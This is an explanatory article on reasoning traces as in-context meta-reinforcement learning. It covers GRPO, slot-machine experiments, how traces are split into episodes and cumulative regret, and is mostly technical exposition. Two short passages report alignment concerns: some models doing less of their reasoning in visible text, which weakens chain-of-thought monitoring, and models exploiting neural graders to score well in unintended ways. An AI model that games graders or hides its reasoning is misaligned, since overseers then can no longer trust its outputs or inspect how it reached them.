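# Reasoning traces as in-context meta-reinforcement learning: how models learn to search within one answer

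## Reasoning models and learning to learn

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and on a hard problem it can run to tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Since early 2025, some researchers have interpreted these traces as records of trial and error, in which the model attempts the problem, learns something from the attempt and makes a better one. On this reading, training a reasoning model is a case of meta-reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to learn. The idea predates reasoning models and is easiest to see in a simpler setting, a row of slot machines.

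### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, the network takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

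The text changes as the model works on an answer. A wrong equation on line 3 is still part of the input at line 30, where the model may return to it, and an abandoned approach remains as evidence of something that failed. The trace therefore works as a memory. A longer trace also adds computation, since each extra token requires another pass through the network. Researchers call the computation used to answer one question test-time compute, and they usually limit it with a token budget, which caps the length of the trace.

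But a trace may not contain all of a model's reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models whose underlying network predicts text more accurately are better at reasoning without a written trace, and that some architecture changes also improve this ability. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reported that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. Claims about search inside a trace cover only the part of the search that the model writes down, and that part may be shrinking.

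### Training on the final answer alone

Long traces of this kind come from reinforcement learning (RL), which lets a system act, scores the result and makes high-scoring actions more likely. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 this way, and it wrote of the earlier GPT-5 that its models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described its method in much more detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It started from a base model, which had so far learned mainly to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked solutions. Training rewarded the model, named R1-Zero, for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. A simple rule compared maths answers with the known result, and a compiler ran submitted programs against test cases. Nothing scored the reasoning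 itself. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer passes is called an outcome reward.

The algorithm that turned those scores into new weights was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor needed a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a half-finished answer was going. Such a network is expensive, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. GRPO drops it and compares the model's answers with each other. For each question the model writes a group of traces, and each trace gets an "advantage":

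advantage = (reward of this trace − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek sampled 16 traces per question for R1-Zero. Take a question on which 4 of the 16 end in the right answer, and ignore the reward for format. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in the four correct traces gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token in the twelve wrong ones gets −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct traces likelier, in the contexts where they occurred, and the tokens of the wrong traces less likely. If only one trace in 16 is right, its tokens get +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that question teach the model nothing. Because the score of a trace depends entirely on its peers, GRPO runs often draw many more samples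 per prompt than older methods do, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. (The algorithm also clips the size of each change and, in its standard form, penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.)

GRPO assigns credit coarsely. If a model makes a false start, catches the error and goes on to answer correctly, the false start gets exactly the same advantage as the recovery. Repetition separates useful tokens from useless ones, because over many questions a helpful habit appears more often in traces that end well. R1-Zero trained on more than five million traces, with 512 in each of its 10,400 updates. Over that run, its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces also grew longer, and passages of checking and reconsidering became more common in them, although the reward had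 no term for either.

### A row of slot machines

A player has 100 pulls to use on ten slot machines. Each machine pays one coin with a fixed probability, but the probabilities differ and the player doesn't know them. The player has to use some pulls to find out what the machines pay (exploration) and should use the rest on the machine that looks best (exploitation). Each exploratory pull on a poor machine lowers the player's expected winnings, but a player who stops exploring too soon may use 90 pulls on a machine that pays 60% of the time when another pays 90% of the time.

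Ordinary RL, run for long enough on a single row of slot machines, produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that pulls one particular machine, such as machine seven. On a new row, that policy will still pull machine seven, even though it is now no more likely to pay well than any other. Meta-reinforcement learning instead gives the policy a new row with freshly drawn probabilities every 100 pulls, and trains it to maximise the total winnings per row, averaged over many rows. Always choosing the same machine no longer helps, so the policy has to learn how to find a good one by sampling some machines, keeping track of what they pay, and moving to the best one at about the right time.

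Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the slow training across tasks the outer loop and the quick adaptation within one task the inner loop. Their example is a robot cook that has to work in a stranger's kitchen. Training it from scratch there would be slow and possibly dangerous. Training it beforehand in one kitchen would teach it where the pots are in that kitchen, while training it across many kitchens could teach it how to look for pots. In their formulation, the identity of the current task is hidden, and everything seen so far is evidence about it. The best next action therefore depends on the whole history, not just the present situation, so the policy needs a memory.

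A policy does not need a separate reward for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, explains that a policy which must maximise total reward over several attempts at the same task has to explore early, because what it learns early helps it earn more reward later. If the first few attempts do not count towards the total, the policy can take more risks with them.

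Beck and colleagues describe two drawbacks of meta-training. It needs far more data than ordinary training, and the procedure it produces is fitted to the training tasks, so it may do badly on other kinds of tasks.

### Learning with the weights fixed

In November 2016, *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a neural network could learn such a procedure without special machinery. Both used recurrent networks, which carry a set of internal numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward. The hidden state persisted while the network faced the same row of machines and was reset for each new row. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusted the weights over thousands of rows to maximise the total reward per row, which amounts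 to minimising cumulative regret, the total shortfall against the best possible play.

The name RL² (RL squared) refers to two speeds of learning, a slow one in the weights and a fast one in the hidden state. The fast learning continues after training, when the weights no longer change. Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with strategies that mathematicians had designed for this problem. The table gives average total winnings.

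| Machines and pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 machines, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 machines, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 100 pulls, the learned procedure performs about as well as the best of the designed ones. With 500 pulls and 50 machines, it falls clearly behind the Gittins index, a strategy that is provably optimal for a closely related version of the problem. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy directly, and the network matched its performance. So the network could represent the better procedure, but the outer RL algorithm had failed to find it. More generally, training on reward may not find a good search procedure even when the network can represent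 one.

Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether the network was learning from rewards as it played. They trained it on 20,000 two-machine rows, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new rows, where it beat Thompson sampling and UCB1 but again did not beat Gittins. When they removed the input that carried the reward from the last pull, performance fell to chance.

In one of their experiments, getting information meant giving up immediate reward. Of eleven machines, one paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which machine paid 5. The player had five pulls. A first pull on the informative machine returns 0.55 on average, against 1.4 for a guess among the other ten, so a player who only looked one pull ahead would never choose it. But over five pulls, one on the informative machine and four on the machine that pays 5 return 20.55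 on average, while guessing returns about 11. The trained network pulled the informative machine first and then went straight to the one that paid 5.

The learned procedure was also narrow in the way Beck and colleagues warn about. Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked pairs of machines, where a high payout on one implies a low payout on the other. These networks did very well on such pairs, but did worse than networks without that training when the two machines were independent, because the procedure they had learned for finding the better machine relied on the link.

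### From slot machines to language models

A language model can do something similar without a recurrent hidden state, because the text in its context can serve as memory. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applied the 2016 framework to language-model agents. On the game Minesweeper, these agents played in more varied ways and succeeded more often than agents trained with ordinary RL. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar games. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on five games including Wordle and Blackjack. The model got three attempts at each puzzle, with its earlier attempts kept in context, and was rewarded for the number of successful attempts. They then tested it on two games it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking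 game Mastermind.

By the third attempt this model solved 55% of the mazes and 59% of the Mastermind codes. A copy trained on the same five games but rewarded for single attempts solved 45% and 21%, which on Mastermind is slightly worse than the untrained original's 27%. There were only two test games, and the gap on mazes is modest. After a failed first attempt at a maze, the single-attempt copy explored nearly as many new squares as the other model (4.11 against 4.69, compared with 1.64 for the original), so ordinary RL also seems to produce some exploration. Still, the Mastermind result is hard to explain unless the model learned to use its earlier attempts.

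In all these cases the environment gives feedback after each action, such as a slot machine's payout or the score for a guess in Mastermind. A model working through a maths problem in a single trace gets no such feedback. In training the reward arrives after the last token, and in ordinary use there is none. Setlur, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LLM test-time compute involves solving a meta-RL problem* that the analogy still holds, because a model can gain information from its own text, for instance by checking a candidate answer, provided that it is better at checking answers than at producing them. They concede that if successive attempts yield no information, the problem reduces to ordinary RL with a larger budget. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying a step or trying another strategy within the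 trace as exploration, and continuing with the current approach as exploitation.

Setlur and colleagues describe the hope behind this work as learning "how" to answer instead of "what" to answer. If a model uses its trace to try, check and revise, then rewarding it over many thousands of problems may teach it a search procedure that it can apply to new problems. What that procedure would aim at is much less clear. The slot-machine player aimed at coins, which were also the reward. A reasoning model's reward is a checker's verdict, and a checker can accept answers that its designers would not. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to grade R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit such graders in large-scale training, scoring well in ways nobody intended. A search trained on verdicts might aim at solving the problem or at getting an answer accepted, and on most training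 problems the two look the same.

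## How one long output is read as a series of attempts

Meta-reinforcement learning needs a family of tasks and several attempts at each, while a language model answering a maths problem seems to have one task and one attempt. Setlur and colleagues therefore treat each problem as a separate task, with its own hidden rule for what earns a reward, and read the long answer as a series of attempts at it. The answer to one problem then corresponds to the 100 pulls on one row of slot machines.

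### The mapping, part by part

RL researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, the dynamics (the rule by which an action leads from one state to the next) and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. For a problem x, Setlur and colleagues define these parts as follows:

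- The first state is the text of x, and each later state is x followed by the tokens written so far.
- An action is a single token.
- The dynamics append the chosen token to the text, so an action never has a surprising result.
- The reward function r(x, ·) gives an output 1 if it contains the right answer and 0 if it doesn't.

All problems share the same possible states, actions and dynamics, but they differ in their starting text and reward function. The training algorithm can look up the reward because the training problems come with answers. On a new problem, the model has no access to the reward function, just as the slot-machine player doesn't know which machine pays best.

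Training then aims for the highest average reward on new problems within a budget of C tokens. Qu and colleagues stress that this budget is larger than a typical correct solution needs, so the model can use tokens on text that wouldn't belong in a textbook solution if that text makes a correct final answer more likely. Meta-RL from scratch is hard, but Setlur and colleagues expect this case to be easier because the model already has a lot of knowledge from pre-training and the dynamics are fully known.

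Duan and colleagues called a series of episodes on one fixed task a "trial". In the mapping, a whole reasoning trace is one trial. Its earlier stretches are training episodes, where a mistake only uses up tokens, and the final answer is the test episode, which has to be right.

Suppose the problem is to factor 8,051. The trace might start by testing 7, which fails because 7 × 1,150 = 8,050, one short. It might then compute 90² − 8,051 = 49 = 7², which gives 8,051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). Those two attempts are training episodes, and the final answer, 83 × 97, is the test episode.

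### Information with nothing coming in from outside

Setlur and colleagues add the condition that each episode must yield information that helps the next one go better. They express this as mutual information, the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. The quantity is I(y\*; tokens so far | x), which measures how much the text so far reveals about the correct answer y\*, given the problem x. They expect it to grow as the trace gets longer. If four candidate answers are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. Ruling one out leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, a gain of about 0.42 bits.

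Taken literally, though, this quantity is always zero for a problem with one right answer. The factors of 8,051 follow from the number itself, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty to reduce. The condition only makes sense if the uncertainty is that of a model with limited computation per token. Setlur and colleagues seem to mean this when they describe episodes as sharpening the model's belief about the reward function, and they acknowledge that the argument still needs formal work.

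On that reading, a model can learn from its own text in a few ways. Writing can bring out a fact stored in the weights, such as the rule for a difference of two squares. It can hold an intermediate result that the network could not have computed in a single forward pass. It can also record the result of a check. Suppose a candidate answer has a 25% chance of being right, and the model's check accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the check accepts the answer, the chance that it is right rises to 50%. If the check accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the chance would stay at 25% however many tokens the model spent on checking. This is why Setlur and colleagues need the model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since its own checks have to stand in for the reward.

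### Why a fully stated problem counts as partially observed

A problem is partially observed when something that affects the outcome is hidden, as the other players' cards are in poker. Setlur and colleagues treat maths problems as partially observed too, even though nothing in them is hidden. Their reason comes from an argument that Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues made in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021).

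Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure, or it can peek through the windows of the habitats, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking is the better strategy. The map contains the full answer, but a robot that has seen only a few maps can't reliably read a new one, so the otters' location is effectively hidden from it.

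Ghosh and colleagues formalize this. After limited training, many different MDPs are still consistent with the agent's experience. They model each test episode as a random draw from those MDPs, without telling the agent which one it got. They call the result an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed MDP in which the agent doesn't know which of the original MDPs it is in. They prove that if the assumed prior over MDPs is right, a policy's average reward in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected reward at test time. As in meta-RL, the best policy may have to use its history to work out which task it faces. Setlur and colleagues draw on this link.

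Ghosh and colleagues also tested agents on naming the item of clothing in a picture. An agent could keep guessing until it was right, but each wrong guess lost the agent a point. When its first guess was wrong, an agent trained with standard RL repeated that guess at every later step. An agent that tried a different candidate after each wrong guess did much better on new pictures, although the two performed equally well in training, where the first guess was right.

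Something similar can happen with maths problems. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO but capped its responses at 32 tokens, which left hardly any room to reason. After several passes through the training set, the model had learned to write down the final answers directly. Its training accuracy matched that of a run with 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems. So a model can earn full reward in training without learning to adapt. Setlur and colleagues list this as an open question and tentatively suggest training on so many problems that memorising them is impractical.

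### Where one attempt ends and the next begins

In the original RL² set-up, the environment ends each episode by sending the agent a termination flag and returning it to a starting state. A reasoning trace has no flag or reset, so whoever analyzes it has to decide where one attempt ends and the next begins.

Qu and colleagues divide a trace into k consecutive segments, or episodes, and where they divide it depends on the purpose. To analyse a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, they started a new episode wherever a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupted the line of thought. An episode can also be one complete attempt at the problem. They also trained models to write a solution, point to a faulty step and resume from there, so that the backtracking separates the episodes. Their formal treatment assumes the same k for every trace, and they merge the extra episodes at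 the end of longer traces.

Zhang and colleagues instead used blocks of 128 tokens, which can end in the middle of an equation. The most common choice is to cut at blank lines, according to *TRACES* (2026), which surveys the options and finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step. The case for blank lines is mostly practical. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that there has been little direct validation, but points to a large human-labelled dataset in which paragraph breaks often coincide with a change of subgoal. A language model could choose the cuts instead, but *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that these cuts vary between runs and that the model may alter the text while marking it. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) uses the word "episode" in a second sense, for functions such as understanding,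 exploring, executing and verifying, so one attempt could contain several episodes.

Where the output is divided into episodes affects the results. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly, if it had to answer immediately, starts at 20% and is 50%, 40% and 80% after three stretches of text. If each stretch is an episode, the chance falls during the second, but if the last two stretches count as one episode, the chance rises in every episode. The total gain is 60 points either way, but claims about steady progress or about other quantities summed over episodes depend on the division. For example, the shortfalls from 100% after each episode add up to 130 points with three episodes and 70 with two.

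Splitting a trace at particular words may also miscount the attempts. Qu and colleagues report that accuracy climbs with each episode in traces of 6 to 10 episodes, but stalls or sometimes falls in traces of 41 to 45. The 44 breaks in a 45-episode trace might separate 45 distinct ideas, or they might partly reflect a verbal habit. Zhang and colleagues found reason to suspect habit in some models. One of their base models used reflective phrases more often than the version they had trained but got fewer answers right, and they judged many of its reflections to be superficial. Complete attempts are the safest unit because each ends in an answer that a checker can mark. For a stretch that ends mid-thought, researchers have to stop the model and make it answer, so the result also depends on how well it answers when interrupted.

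### The missing reward

The biggest difference from classical meta-RL is that a model in the middle of a trace receives no reward between attempts and has only its own text to go on. The 2016 networks that learned to play slot machines relied on seeing the payout after each pull.

Zhang and colleagues note that even the full text of a trace is not a true RL history, because a true history would include the rewards. The missing rewards matter for their main theorem, that a policy that adapts at test time can do exponentially better than the best one that doesn't. In the proof, an agent faces four equally likely answers. A fixed policy is right a quarter of the time, while an adaptive one visits the candidates in turn, sees which one gives a reward, and always succeeds. The advantage grows with the number of candidates, but it comes entirely from seeing the reward at each one.

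Zhang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this view. In a toy task, the agent had to write one particular symbol three times in a row. Each run ended as soon as the agent succeeded, so a continuing run showed that its earlier attempts had failed. Standard RL memorised the two symbols used in training and failed on a third. BARL, their proposed method, learned to move on from sequences it had already tried and generalised well.

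On maths problems, BARL uses the known answers during training to judge which candidate answers the model should already have abandoned, but the model doesn't have those answers once it is trained. BARL beat GRPO by an average of 1.9, 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points on three models. The large gain came in the setting where the agent could tell that it had failed, but the two settings differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

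Several groups have since trained language models on real, separate attempts. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* introduces LaMer, a method that gives an agent up to three tries at the same task from the same starting point and stops when one succeeds. After each failure the agent writes a reflection, and training rewards that reflection according to how the next try goes. On Minesweeper, the best agent trained with ordinary RL won 52.0% of games on the first try and 55.1% within three. LaMer won only 44.1% on the first try but 74.4% within three. On a web-shopping task, success rose from 73.4% to 75.2% with ordinary RL and from 67.8% to 89.1% with LaMer. Meta-RL is meant to teach this trade, in which the agent gives up some success on the first try for a larger gain over later ones.

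In one ablation, LaMer gave an agent three tries at each puzzle in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The agent solved 34.8% of the puzzles when its context held only the record of earlier attempts, and 56.4% when it held only the agent's own written reflections. This bears on reasoning traces because it shows that a model's commentary can help it more than the raw record, at least when real failures prompted the commentary.

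ORBIT, the cross-episode method of Lin and colleagues, does not use prompted reflections. When they compared models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones improved most on the third attempt. First attempts improved only a little, and could be worse with the largest model. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the early attempts more to gather information.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes MR-Search, which comes closer to the situation inside a trace. The agent looks up a question in a copy of Wikipedia, gives an answer, reflects, and then searches and answers again. A checker marks every answer during training, but in use the agent is never told whether an answer was right. With a 7-billion-parameter model, MR-Search averaged 46.0% over seven sets of questions, against 42.1% for a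 model trained with single attempts. It also kept improving when allowed more rounds than the three it had trained on, while the single-attempt model gained little from extra rounds of reflection. This is evidence that a model can learn to use earlier attempts without seeing a score. However, the agent can also find new documents with each search, which a model can't do inside a closed trace.

The table sets these cases side by side.

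| Setting | One attempt | What the agent receives before the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines (RL²) | One pull | The payout |
| Games and similar tasks (LaMer, ORBIT) | One full try at the task | Feedback from the environment; in LaMer also its own reflection |
| Wikipedia search (MR-Search) | One search ending in an answer | Retrieved documents and its own reflection, but no score |
| A single reasoning trace | One stretch of text | Its own text |

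MR-Search also shows that the choice of what counts as an episode affects training as well as analysis. Xiao and colleagues tried a version that treated every call to the search tool as an episode and forced an answer after each one. This version averaged about 42.9% over the same seven sets, losing most of the gain, and on two of the harder sets it scored below the model trained with single attempts.

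### A proof for a very small model

Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that a chain of thought can carry out reinforcement learning in one simple case. The case is policy evaluation, estimating how much future reward a fixed policy will collect from each state, so the model never chooses an action. Its prompt records n steps, each listing a state, the reward that followed and the next state.

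The standard method for this task is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It compares the current estimate for a state with the reward actually received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, and shifts the estimate part of the way towards the second figure. If v(s) = w·x(s) is the estimated value of a state with features x(s), then one update over the whole record is

w_new = w + α × average of [(R + γ·v(next state) − v(state)) × x(state)]

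where R is the reward, γ the discount and α the step size. Take a single state that pays 1 at every step and leads back to itself, with γ = 0.5, so that its true value is 2. Starting from 0 with α = 0.5, the estimates run 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and so on, and each update removes a quarter of the remaining error.

Xie and colleagues show that one attention layer (the component that lets a language model combine information from different parts of its input) can perform exactly this update, given suitable weights. Each step of the "chain of thought" adds the new estimate to the input, and the next step starts from there. After k steps, the error is at most a constant times

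(1 − αμ/2)^k × (initial error) + ε²

where μ is a positive number that depends on the task. The first term shrinks geometrically as the chain gets longer. The second doesn't depend on k, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the record grows. In the one-state example, if the true average reward is 1 but the rewards in the record happen to average 1.1, the estimates will settle at 2.2 however long the chain runs. Extra steps extract more from the evidence in the context, up to the limit of what that evidence supports.

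The third result is that, with these weights, a natural TD-based training loss approaches zero, its lowest possible value, as the chain gets longer. That doesn't guarantee that training will find these weights, so Xie and colleagues also trained a layer on 5,000 randomly generated versions of a small benchmark problem, with 16 steps per chain. The learned weights were close to the pattern in the proof.

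These assumptions differ greatly from how a reasoning model works. The layer uses a simplified, linear form of attention, and its "thoughts" are vectors of numbers rather than sampled words. The training theorem fixes most of the weights in advance and covers only repeated samples from a single task, although the experiment drops both restrictions. The most important difference for the analogy is that the prompt already contains the rewards, while a trace on a maths problem starts without any. The proof therefore covers the step from rewards to better estimates, but not how a model could supply usable rewards for itself.

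## Cumulative regret as a measure of useful reasoning

A model gets no score in the middle of a trace, but a researcher with the answer key can calculate one afterwards by stopping the trace at several points, having the model answer at each one, and checking how often it is right. Qu and colleagues combine these scores into a single number, the cumulative regret from the slot-machine problem, applied to the episodes of a trace.

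### The definition

Suppose a model π writes a trace on a problem x, and the trace divides into k episodes, z₀ to zₖ₋₁. Its cumulative regret is

Δₖ(x; π) = E [ Σⱼ ( J(x; π\*ⱼ) − J(x; μ(· | x, z₀, …, zⱼ)) ) ], with j running from 0 to k − 1

J is a policy's chance of answering x correctly. The best-guess policy, μ, answers from the problem and the episodes written so far. The comparator, π\*ⱼ, is the best policy that fine-tuning the same base model could produce, given the same number of episodes. Each term is therefore the gap between the best achievable chance of success at that point and the model's actual chance. The E averages over the traces that the model might write on the same problem.

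In Qu and colleagues' experiments, μ is the same model that writes the trace. The software cuts the trace after an episode and adds a short message in the model's voice, saying that time is up and it should answer from what it has. The software then closes the thinking section, and the model writes a solution. Repeating this from the same cut gives an estimate of the chance of success.

### Three traces compared

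This example compares three traces on one problem against a comparator that is always right. For each trace, the best guess before any reasoning has a 0.2 chance of being right.

| Trace | After episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7 |

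C ends with the best chance of success but has the most regret, because its first two episodes did not improve the best guess. A and B end with the same chance of success, but B made most of its improvement in its first episode.

Dividing the regret by three gives the average chance of failure for a user who is equally likely to stop the model after one, two or three episodes. That is 0.53 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.57 for C. Regret is therefore a suitable measure when the token budget is unknown in advance. Qu and colleagues want models that are "budget-agnostic" in this sense, and they argue that two simpler training goals don't produce them. Rewarding only the final answer at a fixed budget doesn't reward the model for being ready to answer earlier, so under a smaller budget it may run out of tokens on a problem it could have solved within that budget. Rewarding short answers can make it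 settle on an answer too early when a problem needs exploration.

If the model is certain to get all three episodes, though, C is the best trace. Suppose the model gets the full budget with probability p and otherwise has to stop after one or two episodes, with equal chances. Then C beats B only if p is above about 0.82. p is probably below that for a user who needs a quick answer on a phone and probably above it for someone who leaves a model running overnight on a proof. Final accuracy is the better target for the second user, because only the last answer counts.

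C may not have wasted any tokens either. A long calculation can leave the best guess unchanged until the last line, which gives the answer.

### Regret per token

Two models may divide their work into different numbers of episodes, so Qu and colleagues also measure regret over tokens. They plot accuracy against the token budget, take the area between this curve and a constant accuracy of 1, and divide it by the budget to get normalized regret. If a model's accuracy is 0.2 at every budget up to 8,000 tokens and 0.6 from there to 16,000, its normalized regret at 8,000 tokens is 0.8. At 16,000 tokens, the area is 0.8 × 8,000 + 0.4 × 8,000 = 9,600, so normalized regret is 0.6.

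Normalized regret is a running average of the failure rate, so it lags behind changes in accuracy. If this model's accuracy stays at 0.6 from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, its normalized regret still falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A falling value is therefore weak evidence that a model is still making progress, and it is safer to compare two models at the same budget.

One such comparison resembles that of B and C. The developers of DeepScaleR, a small maths model, trained it first with a budget of about 8,000 tokens and then with 16,000. Training reward kept rising in the second phase, but Qu and colleagues found that the earlier version had lower normalized regret at nearly all budgets. Beyond 8,192 tokens, they had to keep the earlier version going by adding words such as "Wait" when it was about to stop. They conclude that it made more progress per token, though the later version could still be better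 at the end.

The curve also depends on how unfinished traces are counted. The project page for *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Finetuning* describes the curve as the average accuracy of traces that finish within each budget. If unfinished traces are left out of the average instead of counted as failures, accuracy at small budgets will look too high, because traces for easy problems finish first. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), which compares four open models at seven budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens, warns of this bias and reports accuracy both with and without the unfinished answers.

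### Cutting R1's traces short

Qu and colleagues applied the idea to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, whose traces they split at words such as "Wait". They used the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 40 from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. They chose the 40 from the middle of the difficulty range because progress is hard to see on problems the model nearly always or nearly never solves. The model wrote four traces of at most 8,192 tokens for each problem.

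Each episode had to be at least three paragraphs long. The researchers cut the Omni-MATH traces after every five episodes and the AIME traces after every three, and drew eight forced answers at each cut. The average accuracy of these answers estimates the best-guess policy's chance of success. They also took a majority vote over two, four or eight of the answers. Voting can be more accurate than a single answer because wrong answers tend to differ from each other, while correct ones match.

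In traces with 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy climbed steadily, and continuing to reason was a better use of tokens than stopping early and voting. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy stalled or fell, and forcing several answers early in the trace and voting over them did better than taking a single answer after many more episodes. Qu and colleagues find this surprising because voting needs no new knowledge. A model with thousands of tokens available could in principle work out several answers within its trace and pick the most common one.

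The long traces also did worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model built on the same base that answers without a long trace. This comparison favors the Instruct model because it counts a problem as solved if any one of up to 32 answers is right, and a user without the answer key couldn't tell which one. The majority vote is a fairer test because it doesn't require the answer key.

The study has only 280 traces, spread over a wide range of episode counts, so each curve may rest on only a few problems. The problems in the two groups probably also differ in difficulty, since harder problems tend to produce longer traces. This could explain why the long traces end with lower accuracy, but not why accuracy fails to rise within them. The token cap may be part of the reason. Fitting 45 episodes into 8,192 tokens leaves about 180 tokens for each, so these traces changed direction very often, and some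 may have hit the cap before they finished.

### Newer models

The R1 distillations date from January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven reasoning models, six of them from 2026, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus. They used five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and medicine. If a model finished within the budget, they kept its answer; otherwise, they forced one from the partial trace.

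| Token budget | 0 | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 16,000 | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 53.4 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 |

Average accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off without falling, but the results differ widely between tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 72.9% with a budget of 1,500 tokens and 88.3% with the full run. On MedQA, which contains medical exam questions, the figures were 94.1% and 95.1%, so nearly all the reasoning after 1,500 tokens was unnecessary.

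Results on open-ended maths are similar, though they come from older and smaller models. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2 maths and programming problems and interrupted them at points from 10% to 90% of the way through their traces. Later interruptions generally gave better answers. The main exceptions were on programming tasks, where Magistral did slightly better when stopped late than when left to finish.

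Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, forced short answers throughout 500 traces that Qwen3-4B wrote on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In 87.8% of the traces, the model reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later check. The median trace did so after 21% of the tokens. In one trace, though, the forced answer reached the correct value of 107 after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, and settled on 107 only from token 1,573. Regret would count the brief change to 106 as a loss, even though it did not affect the outcome.

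These curves look better than the one for R1's longest traces, but they don't show whether the problem has gone away. None of the three studies groups traces by their number of episodes, and an average over all questions can keep rising while the longest traces stop making progress. In Wang and colleagues' test, the questions that finish early also keep the curve high at large budgets.

### The missing comparator

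Cumulative regret is defined relative to the best policy obtainable from the base model, but nobody has that policy. Qu and colleagues therefore mostly measure regret against a policy that is always right after a single episode.

This doesn't affect comparisons between two models that have the same base and face the same problems with the same budget, because the comparator cancels out. The regrets of traces A and B differ by 0.7 whatever the comparator is. But it does matter when judging a single model. A problem beyond the base model adds 1 to the regret with every episode, however sensibly the model reasons. If trace C came from a harder problem, where even the best policy had chances of success of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, its true regret would be zero instead of 1.7.

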